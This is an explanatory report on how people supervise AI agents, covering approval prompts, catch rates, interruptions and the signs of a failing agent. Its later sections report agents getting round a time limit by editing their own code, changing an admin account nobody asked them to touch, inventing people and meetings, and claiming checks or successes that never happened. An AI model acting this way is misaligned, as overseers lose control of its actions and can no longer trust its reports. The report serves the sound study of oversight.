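# Human supervision of AI agents: how review is designed, how often it happens and where it fails

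## What does it mean for a person to supervise an AI agent?

A person supervises an AI agent by approving, watching or checking its work, with the power to stop or correct it. An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own to pursue a goal, using tools to run commands, send messages, edit files or fill in forms on websites. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a deliberate activity, made up of monitoring and intervening, that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. By "deliberate" they mean that someone has to assign a person to the job, rather than rely on whoever happens to be near the screen.

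### How an agent works

The field has no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges this and adopts a definition based on tools. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from the same company, emphasizes self-direction, meaning that the model decides how to reach the user's goal instead of following a fixed script. It plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it finishes or needs something from a person.

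Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and one hotel night for a meeting, for under 600 euros in total. The agent reads the employee's email to find the date, searches for flights, compares prices, enters the passenger's details, pays with the company card, reserves a room, adds the trip to the calendar and emails the itinerary to the host. Each of these steps is a tool call, which is a single action an agent takes through a tool. The sequence isn't written in advance, and if no flight fits the budget, the agent may try a different airport or a cheaper hotel.

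The whole errand is one session, a continuous stretch of work by an agent on behalf of a user. Sessions have no fixed end. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the agent's loop runs until the model finishes on its own, unless the developer caps turns or spending. Anthropic also has a guide to "always-on" agents that run indefinitely across many sessions.

The employee sees the trace, which is the record shown to a reviewer of what the agent planned, what it did and what it said about its work. Engineers often use the word more broadly. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, defines a trace as the complete record of a run, including the model's reasoning and intermediate results, while hamel.dev, a site with advice on testing AI products, warns that software vendors define the term differently. The narrower sense is more useful for supervision, because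 a complete log on a server doesn't help a reviewer who receives only a three-line summary. Even a complete trace is different from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent finishes by announcing a successful booking, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### Why people supervise agents at all

The most obvious reason to supervise agents is that they still make mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 paper on how users find agents' errors, describes substantial deficiencies in current systems' performance. Because an agent builds each step on earlier ones, an early mistake can affect every later step. Agents are also less reliable over repeated use than a single success rate may suggest. In Anthropic's illustration, an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time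 (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

Testing an AI agent before release cannot rule out failures once it is in use. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that developers build agents to be flexible, so no one can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, let alone every way it might fail. Testing long sequences also costs much more than testing single answers. They conclude that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it works. Their argument shows a need for checking at run time, but does not by itself show that the checker must be a person or that people are good at it.

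Supervision also involves who answers for the result. The airline will charge the employee's company whether a person or an agent pressed the button. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 research seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists accountability among the aims of oversight, along with reducing risk and preserving human agency. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

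There are serious doubts about whether human oversight works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results from research on the question. It also relays the objection that organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to decide better than a human expert, so it is unclear why the expert's corrections should improve its decisions. One answer is that a system can be better on average and still fail badly in cases that a person would recognise. For example, an employee may know that the host of a meeting hates early starts when the agent does not. Gaube and colleagues worry that badly designed oversight makes a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Accountability alone is therefore a weak reason for supervision, because making someone responsible does not in itself prevent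 errors.

The supervisor of an AI agent is often its user. Mitchell and colleagues stress that the person who wants a trip booked quickly must also catch the agent's mistakes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) anticipates that such oversight of less critical tasks will spread to a wider range of people. Most of them will not have trained for it.

### In the loop, on the loop and afterwards

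A person is "in the loop" when the agent needs that person's approval before it completes an action. The agent fills in the payment page and waits for the employee to approve or reject the purchase. A person is "on the loop" when the agent acts while the person watches and can stop it. In this case, the agent pays without waiting unless the employee interrupts. When review happens afterwards, the agent finishes the job and someone checks the bookings that evening or at the end of the month.

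*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes "in the loop" from "on the loop" by the person's causal role. A person in the loop must contribute before the process can produce a decision, while a person on the loop can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. The paper illustrates the difference with two neighbouring levels on an older scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. If an employee reviewing a purchase goes to lunch and misses the deadline, the purchase is blocked at level 5 but goes through at level 6.

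Baum and Laux treat review afterwards as a delayed form of being on the loop, which mostly corrects what the system will do next. Review counts as "afterwards" when the action can no longer be changed, regardless of how much time has passed. If the travel company issues tickets at midnight unless someone cancels, an employee who checks the list at six in the evening can still change that night's bookings. The same check the next morning can only lead to a refund request or a better instruction for the next trip.

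They add another kind of control, in which a person limits what the agent may do before it starts, such as by setting a spending cap or a list of approved hotels. They expect this to remain workable where agents act too fast for anyone to react, though they leave the full case for later work. One person can hold several of these positions at once. Anthropic gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read the calendar but requires approval before it sends an invitation.

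Writers use "in the loop" in different ways. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three traditions: aviation, where an operator prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where a person authorises force; and machine learning, where people supply labels and feedback for training. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, it describes a person who reviews and steers the agent throughout a task. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies it to systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively, and uses "AI-in-the-loop" only for those in which a human makes the final decision.

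Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls made through its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", a much looser condition than approval of each action. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found in manual checks that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats the estimate as an upper bound. However, Anthropic cannot see reviews that its customers carry out later in their own systems.

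A person's position also doesn't determine whether their supervision is effective. Baum and Laux acknowledge that a required sign-off is a gate even if the person signs without reading. They hold that effective oversight also requires capacity, information and authority.

### Four steps that can each fail

According to Gaube and colleagues, oversight can succeed only if the relevant information is available, the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, the overseer is able to act, and a suitable intervention exists. For an agent's work, this means that an error must be visible, and the person must notice it, judge it to be an error, and stop or undo it in time.

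Suppose the host in Lisbon wrote the meeting date as 5/12, meaning 5 December, and the agent booked for 12 May.

- **Visible.** The trace might show the travel date, or it might show only the destination and the price. In the second case even a careful reader has nothing to find.
- **Noticed.** The date may sit in the middle of a long list of completed actions, and the employee's eye slides past it.
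- **Judged to be an error.** The employee sees "12 May" and assumes that the host has moved the meeting.
- **Stopped or undone in time.** The employee understands the mistake, but free cancellation ended yesterday, or only the finance department can cancel.

Some invented numbers show how quickly these losses add up. Say that 80% of errors are visible in the trace, that the reviewer notices 60% of the visible ones, correctly judges 90% of those noticed, and stops or undoes 80% of those judged correctly. Out of 100 errors, 80 are visible, 48 get noticed, about 43 get recognised for what they are, and about 35 get stopped:

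0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.35

No single step here looks disastrous, but the success rates multiply, so roughly two errors in three get through. Raising the share of errors noticed from 60% to 90% would raise the share stopped to about 52%, while perfect judgement, with everything else unchanged, would raise it only to about 38%.

Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might hope. If two reviewers each had an independent 35% chance of stopping an error, at least one of them would stop about 57% of errors. But both read the same trace, so neither can see the 20% of errors that do not appear in it. Allowing for that, and treating the other steps as independent, they would stop about 54%. Stopping more than 80% would require a better trace or a check of the outcome itself, however many reviewers were added.

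Multiplying the percentages is a simplification. Each percentage applies only to the errors that passed the previous step, and the steps can influence one another. Gaube and colleagues note that how burdensome people expect intervening to be affects how they interpret what they see. For example, an employee who expects to spend an hour on the phone to the airline may find reasons to think that 12 May is probably right.

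### Measuring a reviewer

The 35% in this example is a catch rate, the share of real errors or dangerous actions that a reviewer notices and stops. It should be read alongside the false alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions that a reviewer wrongly rejects. An employee who rejects every purchase has a perfect catch rate but also blocks the purchases needed to get to Lisbon. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. A reviewer who demands less evidence will generally catch more errors but also stop more good work. Better information can improve both rates at once.

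Detection delay, the time between an agent's error and the moment a responsible person learns of it, also matters. If the agent buys the wrong ticket at ten on Monday morning and the employee finds out at four on Wednesday afternoon, the delay is 54 hours. Whether that is long depends on reversibility, which is how fully someone can undo an action and at what cost. A ticket with 24 hours of free cancellation is easy to reverse on Monday evening but expensive to reverse by Wednesday, while an email to a customer is irreversible as soon as the agent sends it.

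Anthropic classed most actions on its public API as low-risk and only 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible. In a sample the size of Anthropic's, 998,481 tool calls, that share comes to about 8,000. The classifications are Claude's estimates and cover only one company's traffic. Anthropic also had to analyse the calls in isolation, which could miss a series of small changes that are each easy to reverse but together cause damage that cannot be undone.

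The large share of harmless actions also explains why a low rejection rate, taken alone, does not show poor review. The rejection rate mixes two things:

rejection rate = (share of bad actions × catch rate) + (share of acceptable actions × false alarm rate)

If 10 of 1,000 approval requests are bad, a perfect reviewer rejects those 10 and nothing else, a rejection rate of 1%. A reviewer who rejects one request in a hundred at random, without reading any, also rejects about 1%, but catches only about 1% of the bad requests. A manager who sees only the number of rejections cannot tell the two reviewers apart. Someone has to know independently which requests were bad. An approval experiment with 1,053 testers met this requirement by presenting them with a dangerous action.

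## At what points can a person step in, and which of them do people use?

A person can step in at seven points in an agent's task. They can set limits before it starts, approve its plan, approve single actions, interrupt it while it works, answer its questions, check the finished result, or review the records later. Stepping in early leaves more time to prevent harm, but the person has to judge work the agent hasn't done yet. If they wait, they can judge the work itself, though some of it may be impossible to change.

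Magentic-UI, a research interface for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files, offers most of these controls in one place. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* gives the example of a user who asks such an agent to buy tickets to local museums.

### Setting limits beforehand

At this stage the person sees only settings, not the agent's work. A limit can still prevent a great deal, because it rules out a whole class of actions that no one then has to catch one by one. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society (Passi and Singh, 2026), gives examples such as restricting which folders and outside services an agent can reach, or capping its computing time and number of tool calls. Magentic-UI keeps the agent's browser, code and files in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer, which limits the damage a mistake can do to the rest of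 the machine.

A limit holds only if the agent cannot change it. Passi and Singh describe a test of the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

To set limits on an agent, a person also has to anticipate what it might do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced users of coding agents about how they supervise those agents. All 17 saw a need to constrain their agents, but the work they put into it varied widely. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another developer had seen videos about custom settings but used the default mode. Several felt that they had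 little control over how the agent worked. One used agents that a different team had set up, and he didn't think he had any say in which model they ran. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the authors did, and most had years of programming experience. Less experienced users probably find it harder to constrain their agents.

### Approving the plan

In a feature called co-planning, Magentic-UI shows the user its planned steps and lets them edit the plan before anything runs. The museum visitor could change the plan so that the agent buys from the museums' official websites instead of resellers. Correcting a misunderstanding takes very little effort at this point, because there is no work to undo.

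Some evidence suggests that mistakes enter early enough for this to matter. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems and mark where each error began. In the 88 runs from one public collection, the median error entered 18% of the way through. In 37 of those runs, the error came before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, usually because the plan or the agents' list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. Each of Claude's annotations points to a particular step, but no person has yet independently checked them against the records.

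Approving the plan would still leave many errors uncaught. Of the 95 failures, 13 began when the task was set, 24 during planning and 34 during execution, when a sound plan could already have been in place.

The developers in the interviews put a lot of effort into planning. They drafted designs with the agent, asked it to justify its choices, and broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. One sometimes wrote the crucial part of the code himself to show the agent what he meant. They found it hard to know how much detail to give. The agent may miss requirements that seem obvious to a developer, such as security, but spelling everything out can take longer than doing the job.

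Passi and Singh saw the same difficulty in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing whether agents could do ordinary laboratory analysis. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions than with detailed ones, but the detailed ones cost more to run. By writing detailed instructions, the researchers might also have already done the scientific thinking they wanted to test.

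Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove they review plans more carefully, because a user may reject a safe plan if they prefer a different design, whereas most single commands are routine and deserve approval.

### Approving single actions

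Magentic-UI requests approval based on whether the user could undo the action. Its developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible (*Magentic-UI*, 2025). The interface always requests approval for the first group, which includes uploading a file, and never for the second, which includes scrolling a page. The third group includes clicking a button, which could open a menu or submit a payment. For these actions, a separate language model assesses whether the user has to approve the proposed action.

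An approval prompt shows the user one proposed action, which they can approve or reject before it happens. However, prompts appear only for actions that look consequential. An agent can choose the wrong day for the museum through a series of harmless clicks, and the first prompt may come at the payment page. The user can still stop the purchase there if the date is visible and they read it.

Claude Code used to request approval much more often. By default, it did so for every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the computer's operating system). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant that a user couldn't start a large task and walk away.

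Many users stopped approving actions one at a time. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent runs without manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Part of the rise may have occurred because approval prompts were on by default, and users who preferred to work without them had to find the setting first.

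Anthropic's August figures show how people avoided the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule, a saved instruction that lets certain shell commands run without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are sensible, such as one that lets the agent run a single known set of tests. But 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general programming language such as Python. Anthropic treats the two as practically equivalent, because a Python program can do almost anything that a shell command can.

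Beyond the rules, 62% of users had switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts already off. Anthropic published these numbers while announcing that a screening classifier, a separate model that judges each action, would replace most prompts, so it had a reason to emphasise how poorly the prompts worked. Still, the numbers mostly count settings and clicks, which are less open to interpretation than whether someone was paying attention. They predate 14 August 2026, when the classifier became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

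On Anthropic's public API, people seem to be less involved in harder work. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give the agent more freedom. Like the 73% figure for all tool calls, both percentages are upper bounds based on Claude's classifications. The gap between them could be misleading if Claude overstated human involvement more often on one kind of task.

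Organisations that build agents into their own products may keep people more closely involved. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines 20 case studies with a survey of people who build agents, which received 306 valid responses between July and October 2025. Of these, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use, whose user numbers ranged from tens to more than a million. According to Anthropic's summary, the survey found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. The survey reached respondents through agent-building events, an online course and professional networks, so they aren't a random sample, and practice may have changed since.

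### Watching live and interrupting

While the museum agent works, Magentic-UI shows its browser live beside a written list of its actions. The user can take over the browser at any time, for example to get past a menu that the agent can't handle. Someone who is watching can catch errors that no permission prompt covers, such as the wrong date, before the agent reaches the payment page. But this takes continuous attention, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating the task. In one study, eight of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review its work.

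The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. Most never looked for the agent's reasoning during a run, and those who did skimmed it. The researchers suspect this is because the developers gave their agents small jobs, typically lasting between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so it was easier to wait for the result. The developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent halfway also worked badly for some of them. One developer found that his agent didn't get back on track even with the right information, so he would stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again.

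Watching becomes more practical if the person knows what to look for. In the biology laboratory, one task was to work out from video when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't follow this pattern, something has already gone wrong. Ryo can see this in seconds without reading the agent's log.

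A quick check like this can also miss errors. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, starts from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame, but the legs still alternate and the plot still looks plausible.

Usage data from Claude Code seem at first to contradict the interviews. Anthropic measured how often people interrupt a turn, the period between Claude starting work and stopping. People with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns are getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

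An interruption doesn't have to come from careful watching, however. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, along with 500,000 completed turns to see why the agent had stopped. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
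| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of the interruptions added information or corrected something. If the same mix holds for experienced users, they add information or make a correction in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.03). Many of the other interruptions, such as stopping a program that has become unresponsive, require no understanding of the work. Anthropic's model classified all the interruptions, as well as the reasons for its own pauses, and privacy rules prevented the company's staff from reading the conversations to check its classifications.

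### Answering the agent's questions

When an agent stops to ask a specific question, the person can answer it before the agent proceeds on a guess. This takes less attention than watching the agent work, though the agent may have to wait until someone answers. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company also says that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a mode for drafting plans may affect the numbers.

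Relying on an agent to ask for help has a serious weakness, because the agent asks only about doubts it has. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence against the error appeared before the failure. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. One agent assigned to verify the answer noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. A user who waited for the agent to ask would not have heard about most of these errors.

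### Checking the finished result

At the end of a task, Magentic-UI presents the answer with a summary of how the agent reached it. At that point the reviewer can judge the finished work, but can prevent only effects that haven't happened yet, such as the release of faulty code.

The developers discussed this form of supervision most. How thoroughly they did it depended on the stakes. One who worked on code that other systems relied on said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others let the agent work freely on prototypes that weren't meant for real use.

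Developers were slow to read code they hadn't written. To change a font size, one had to spend a long time working out how the program fitted together. Each correction also added work, because the agent might alter other parts of the program while fixing one problem, so the developer had to review everything again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers coped by using four rules of thumb:

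- **If the plan is good, the work is good.** They checked the plan carefully and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- **If the tests pass, the code is correct.** Reading test results is much faster than reading code, but several developers pointed out that this depends on the quality of the tests.
- **A quick look will reveal problems.** They skimmed summaries, file names and explanations, and sometimes asked the agent to draw a diagram of its changes.
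- **In unfamiliar territory, trust the agent.** One developer released a feature in a programming language that he hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same instructions and felt more confident when they agreed.

The first three rules save effort, and they may work well when the agent follows its plan and the tests cover what matters. The fourth is harder to defend because it relaxes the check where the person is least able to spot a mistake. Agreement between two agents helps only to the extent that they don't miss the same mistakes.

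### Going through the records later

An agent's result can look right even when its method was wrong. Another of the biology laboratory's tasks was to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Instead it used one fly's data to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed, though the same method could fail on another group of flies. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reconstructed what the agent had done.

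Review of this kind can still stop people from relying on a bad result, and it can lead to stricter limits next time, but it requires a lot of reading. Passi and Singh describe a study in which a system of five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to reach an answer, and the log was 7,230 words long. Asking the agent to explain its actions afterwards isn't a reliable shortcut, because such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

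### Is the move away from step-by-step approval a better strategy or a loss of supervision?

Anthropic interprets its data as showing that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that people can supervise well without approving every action, as long as they are in a position to intervene when it matters. It advises governments not to require approval of every action, because it expects such a requirement to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

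There are good practical reasons for the change. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), another Anthropic publication, points out that approving each command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, although he doesn't think automated screening removes the danger. Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose study doesn't promote such a product, describe the developers' rules of thumb as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read.

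Passi and Singh, who are more worried, argue that to oversee an agent effectively, a person must know what it can and can't do, see what it is doing, have control over how it works, and be able to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, because it is easier to add a confirmation prompt than to give a usable account of the agent's work. But being able to pause an agent is of little use to people who can't tell when they should. If they switch off the prompts without gaining a better view of the work, they have less influence over the outcome but are still responsible for it.

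The rise in interruptions is the main evidence that experienced users are still supervising, but it is weaker than it looks. Anthropic notes that these users may be taking on harder tasks, which would need more human input. The most experienced are also unusually heavy users. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. The published averages also don't show that the people who switched off the prompts are the same people who interrupt more.

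The evidence for a loss of supervision is limited too. It comes from two studies, one based on 17 interviews and the other on laboratory work, and Samir Passi was an author of both. The developers who rarely watched their agents mostly gave them short tasks and checked the results afterwards, which may be adequate. Anthropic reports that among its own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People step in less when an agent needs less correction, but the same decline could also occur if they were missing more of its mistakes. The higher success rate doesn't rule that out, because Claude, not a person, judged which tasks had succeeded.

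It is also unclear how much people could achieve by doing more review. Wang and colleagues' annotations suggest that human review could have caught the error in 31 of the 95 failed runs, compared with 70 for an independent automated judge. These figures are Claude's judgements about what might have helped, and nobody reran the tasks to test them. In 92 of the runs, the agents took no action on any shared or outside system, so the sample contains very few of the actions for which human approval is most valuable.

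The case for stepping back is strongest in work like software development, where someone can test and review the code before releasing it. It is much weaker for irreversible actions, because the agent may already have sent the email or deleted the data by the time a person interrupts. Magentic-UI prompts the user before irreversible actions but not harmless ones, whereas a broad allow-rule removes the prompt for both. How much protection people lose by using such a rule depends on how many dangerous actions they would have stopped when prompted.

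## How does a failing agent show itself to a reviewer?

A reviewer has four kinds of evidence, none of which reveals every failure: the result; the agent's report of its work; the actual state of the files, accounts or systems it touched; and its use of time, money and tool calls.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | In the Lisbon errand | Failures it tends to reveal | Failures it can miss |
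|---|---|---|---|
| Result | The itinerary | A missing or plainly wrong answer | A plausible answer from a bad method |
| The agent's own account | Its messages, notes and stated reasons | Drift, doubts, a plan that rests on a wrong assumption | Anything the agent left out or made up |
| State of the systems | The airline's booking record, the calendar, the card statement | False claims of success, changes nobody asked for | Changes in places nobody checks |
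| Use of resources | Minutes, tool calls, euros | Loops, stalls, overspending | A quick and cheap mistake |

The reviewer usually gets the result and the agent's account without effort, but has to open the airline's website or the card statement to check the state. Resource figures take the least skill to read, because a reviewer can see that a five-minute errand has run for an hour without understanding the work.

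Receiving a result is weak evidence that an agent succeeded. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 23 ended with no answer and 72 with a wrong output. A reviewer who checked only whether an answer had arrived would have missed about three-quarters of the failures.

Sometimes the final answer doesn't come from an agent. In 26 of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent, and the run crashed. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The log recorded the crash, but someone who read only the answer would have had no reason to suspect it. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a text search, so the count doesn't depend on Claude's annotations.

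### Repetition and rising cost

Repetition is a warning sign when nothing changes between attempts. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a specific colleague where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent sent the question to the wrong colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, before it had copied any code.

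Each of those status reports would have looked reasonable on its own. The failure was visible in how many there were, given that the agent took only 98 actions. Claude judged that a rule for stopping stalled agents could have applied to 38 of the 95 failed runs. A rule based on identical actions would miss some loops. In some runs the coordinating agent noticed that it was repeating itself and made a new plan, which changed its next action but not the mistaken belief behind it, so the loop returned in a different form. It is probably more useful to track the time since the agent last produced something new, such as a file or a test result.

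Reviewers also need something to compare an agent's spending with. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop's steepest loss came from a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius then offered for less than it had paid. A reviewer would have had to compare the purchase price with the selling price to see the mistake, because shops often place large orders and the size of the bill would not have revealed it.

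### Actions wider than the request, and new routes after a refusal

Before it waited for Alex Turner, the agent had opened the user administration page in the company chat and changed the name on the administrator's account it was using to "Alex Turner". Nobody had asked it to change the user directory, and it never changed the name back.

The agent's status reports didn't reveal its overreach. The evidence was in the trace, as one action among 98, and in the chat system's list of users. A reviewer can look for this kind of overreach without following every step, by comparing the systems the agent changed with those the task required. This task required a message, a copy of some code and a running server.

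Overreach is easier to notice when the agent needs a person's cooperation. In the second phase of the office shop, an employee told Claudius that people were taking items without paying. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes how Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage.

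Reviewers also have reason to look closely at what an agent does after someone tells it no, because it may try to reach the same goal another way. This can be harmless, as it was at a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs opened in April 2026. An agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, although it had no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that when staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The staff lost nothing, because Mona suggested the alternative to them instead of carrying it out.

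The AI Scientist's attempt to extend its own time limit was more serious because the workaround removed the restriction itself. In a trace, both cases look like a blocked action followed by a different action with the same purpose, so the reviewer has to check whether the reason for the block still applies. Booking another hotel is sensible if the Lisbon one has no rooms, but if the company card is declined because the trip is over budget, the agent shouldn't pay with a colleague's card, since the trip would still be over budget.

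### Invented facts and false claims of success

For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Anthropic also describes a longer episode that began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025, when Claudius reported discussing restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, though nobody of that name worked there. After an employee pointed this out, Claudius claimed overnight to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

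People recognised these inventions quickly because they knew who worked at Andon Labs and that software can't wear a blazer. An invented supplier or price would have been harder to spot. The agent's notes would have misled anyone who used them to find out what had happened, because they recorded a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke, and no such meeting took place.

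Wang and colleagues traced 25 of the 95 failures they studied to a fabrication, in which an agent claimed a fact, a search result or a check it had never obtained, or gave a tool a made-up input. Some were easy to recognise. In one, the agent gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real input, and the tool still reported success. "Success" in a log may therefore mean only that a program ran without an error.

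A reviewer can often check an agent's claim about a finished action against a record that the agent didn't write. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it doesn't, and claimed to have signed the lease, which Andon Labs had signed. A reviewer could disprove both claims by looking at the shelves and the lease. Luna speaks using a faster, cheaper model that is more prone to confusion than the one it uses for written work, so its spoken answers may be a poor guide to how it manages the shop.

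A quick check of the numbers in a status report can also reveal errors. In the second phase of Project Vend, the office shop had a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. One of its messages gave a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80. The error of about $64 did no harm, but it shows that a figure given to the cent can still be wrong.

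### Drift from the original goal

An agent named Seymour Cash was supposed to make another agent, Claudius, more disciplined, but Anthropic staff sometimes woke up to find that the two had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one message, an agent celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of work that had supposedly taken the business from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. Anyone reading the messages would have quickly seen that something was wrong, but nobody was reading them at night, so the chat went on for hours. Comparing the number of messages with sales could have alerted staff earlier.

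Drift can also look sensible at every step. In the first phase, an employee questioned the 25% staff discount because almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed, announced that it would abolish discount codes, and was offering them again within days. A single discount on a bag of crisps looks like ordinary customer service. To recognise the problem, a reviewer would have to remember the earlier decision or check later actions against a list of such decisions.

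### How an early error is kept and reused

An agent can make an error early in a run that nobody notices until much later. In the runs for which Wang and colleagues had numbered steps, the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. Because many runs were short, the median gap was only 5.5 steps, but the longest was 126. They also cite an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs, which likewise found that the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later.

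In 74 of the 95 failures, the agents kept the wrong information and used it again. It typically first appeared in a plan or a list of facts, was passed to another agent in a message, and then became the basis for an action. Misread information took the longest to produce a symptom, with a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 5 for invented facts.

The Lisbon errand shows why this makes errors harder to find. If the agent reads 5/12 as 12 May, it puts that date in its notes, then in the flight booking, the hotel reservation, the calendar and the email to the host. An employee who compares these records will find that they all match, because they all come from the same misreading. The employee can find the error only by checking the host's original message or asking the host.

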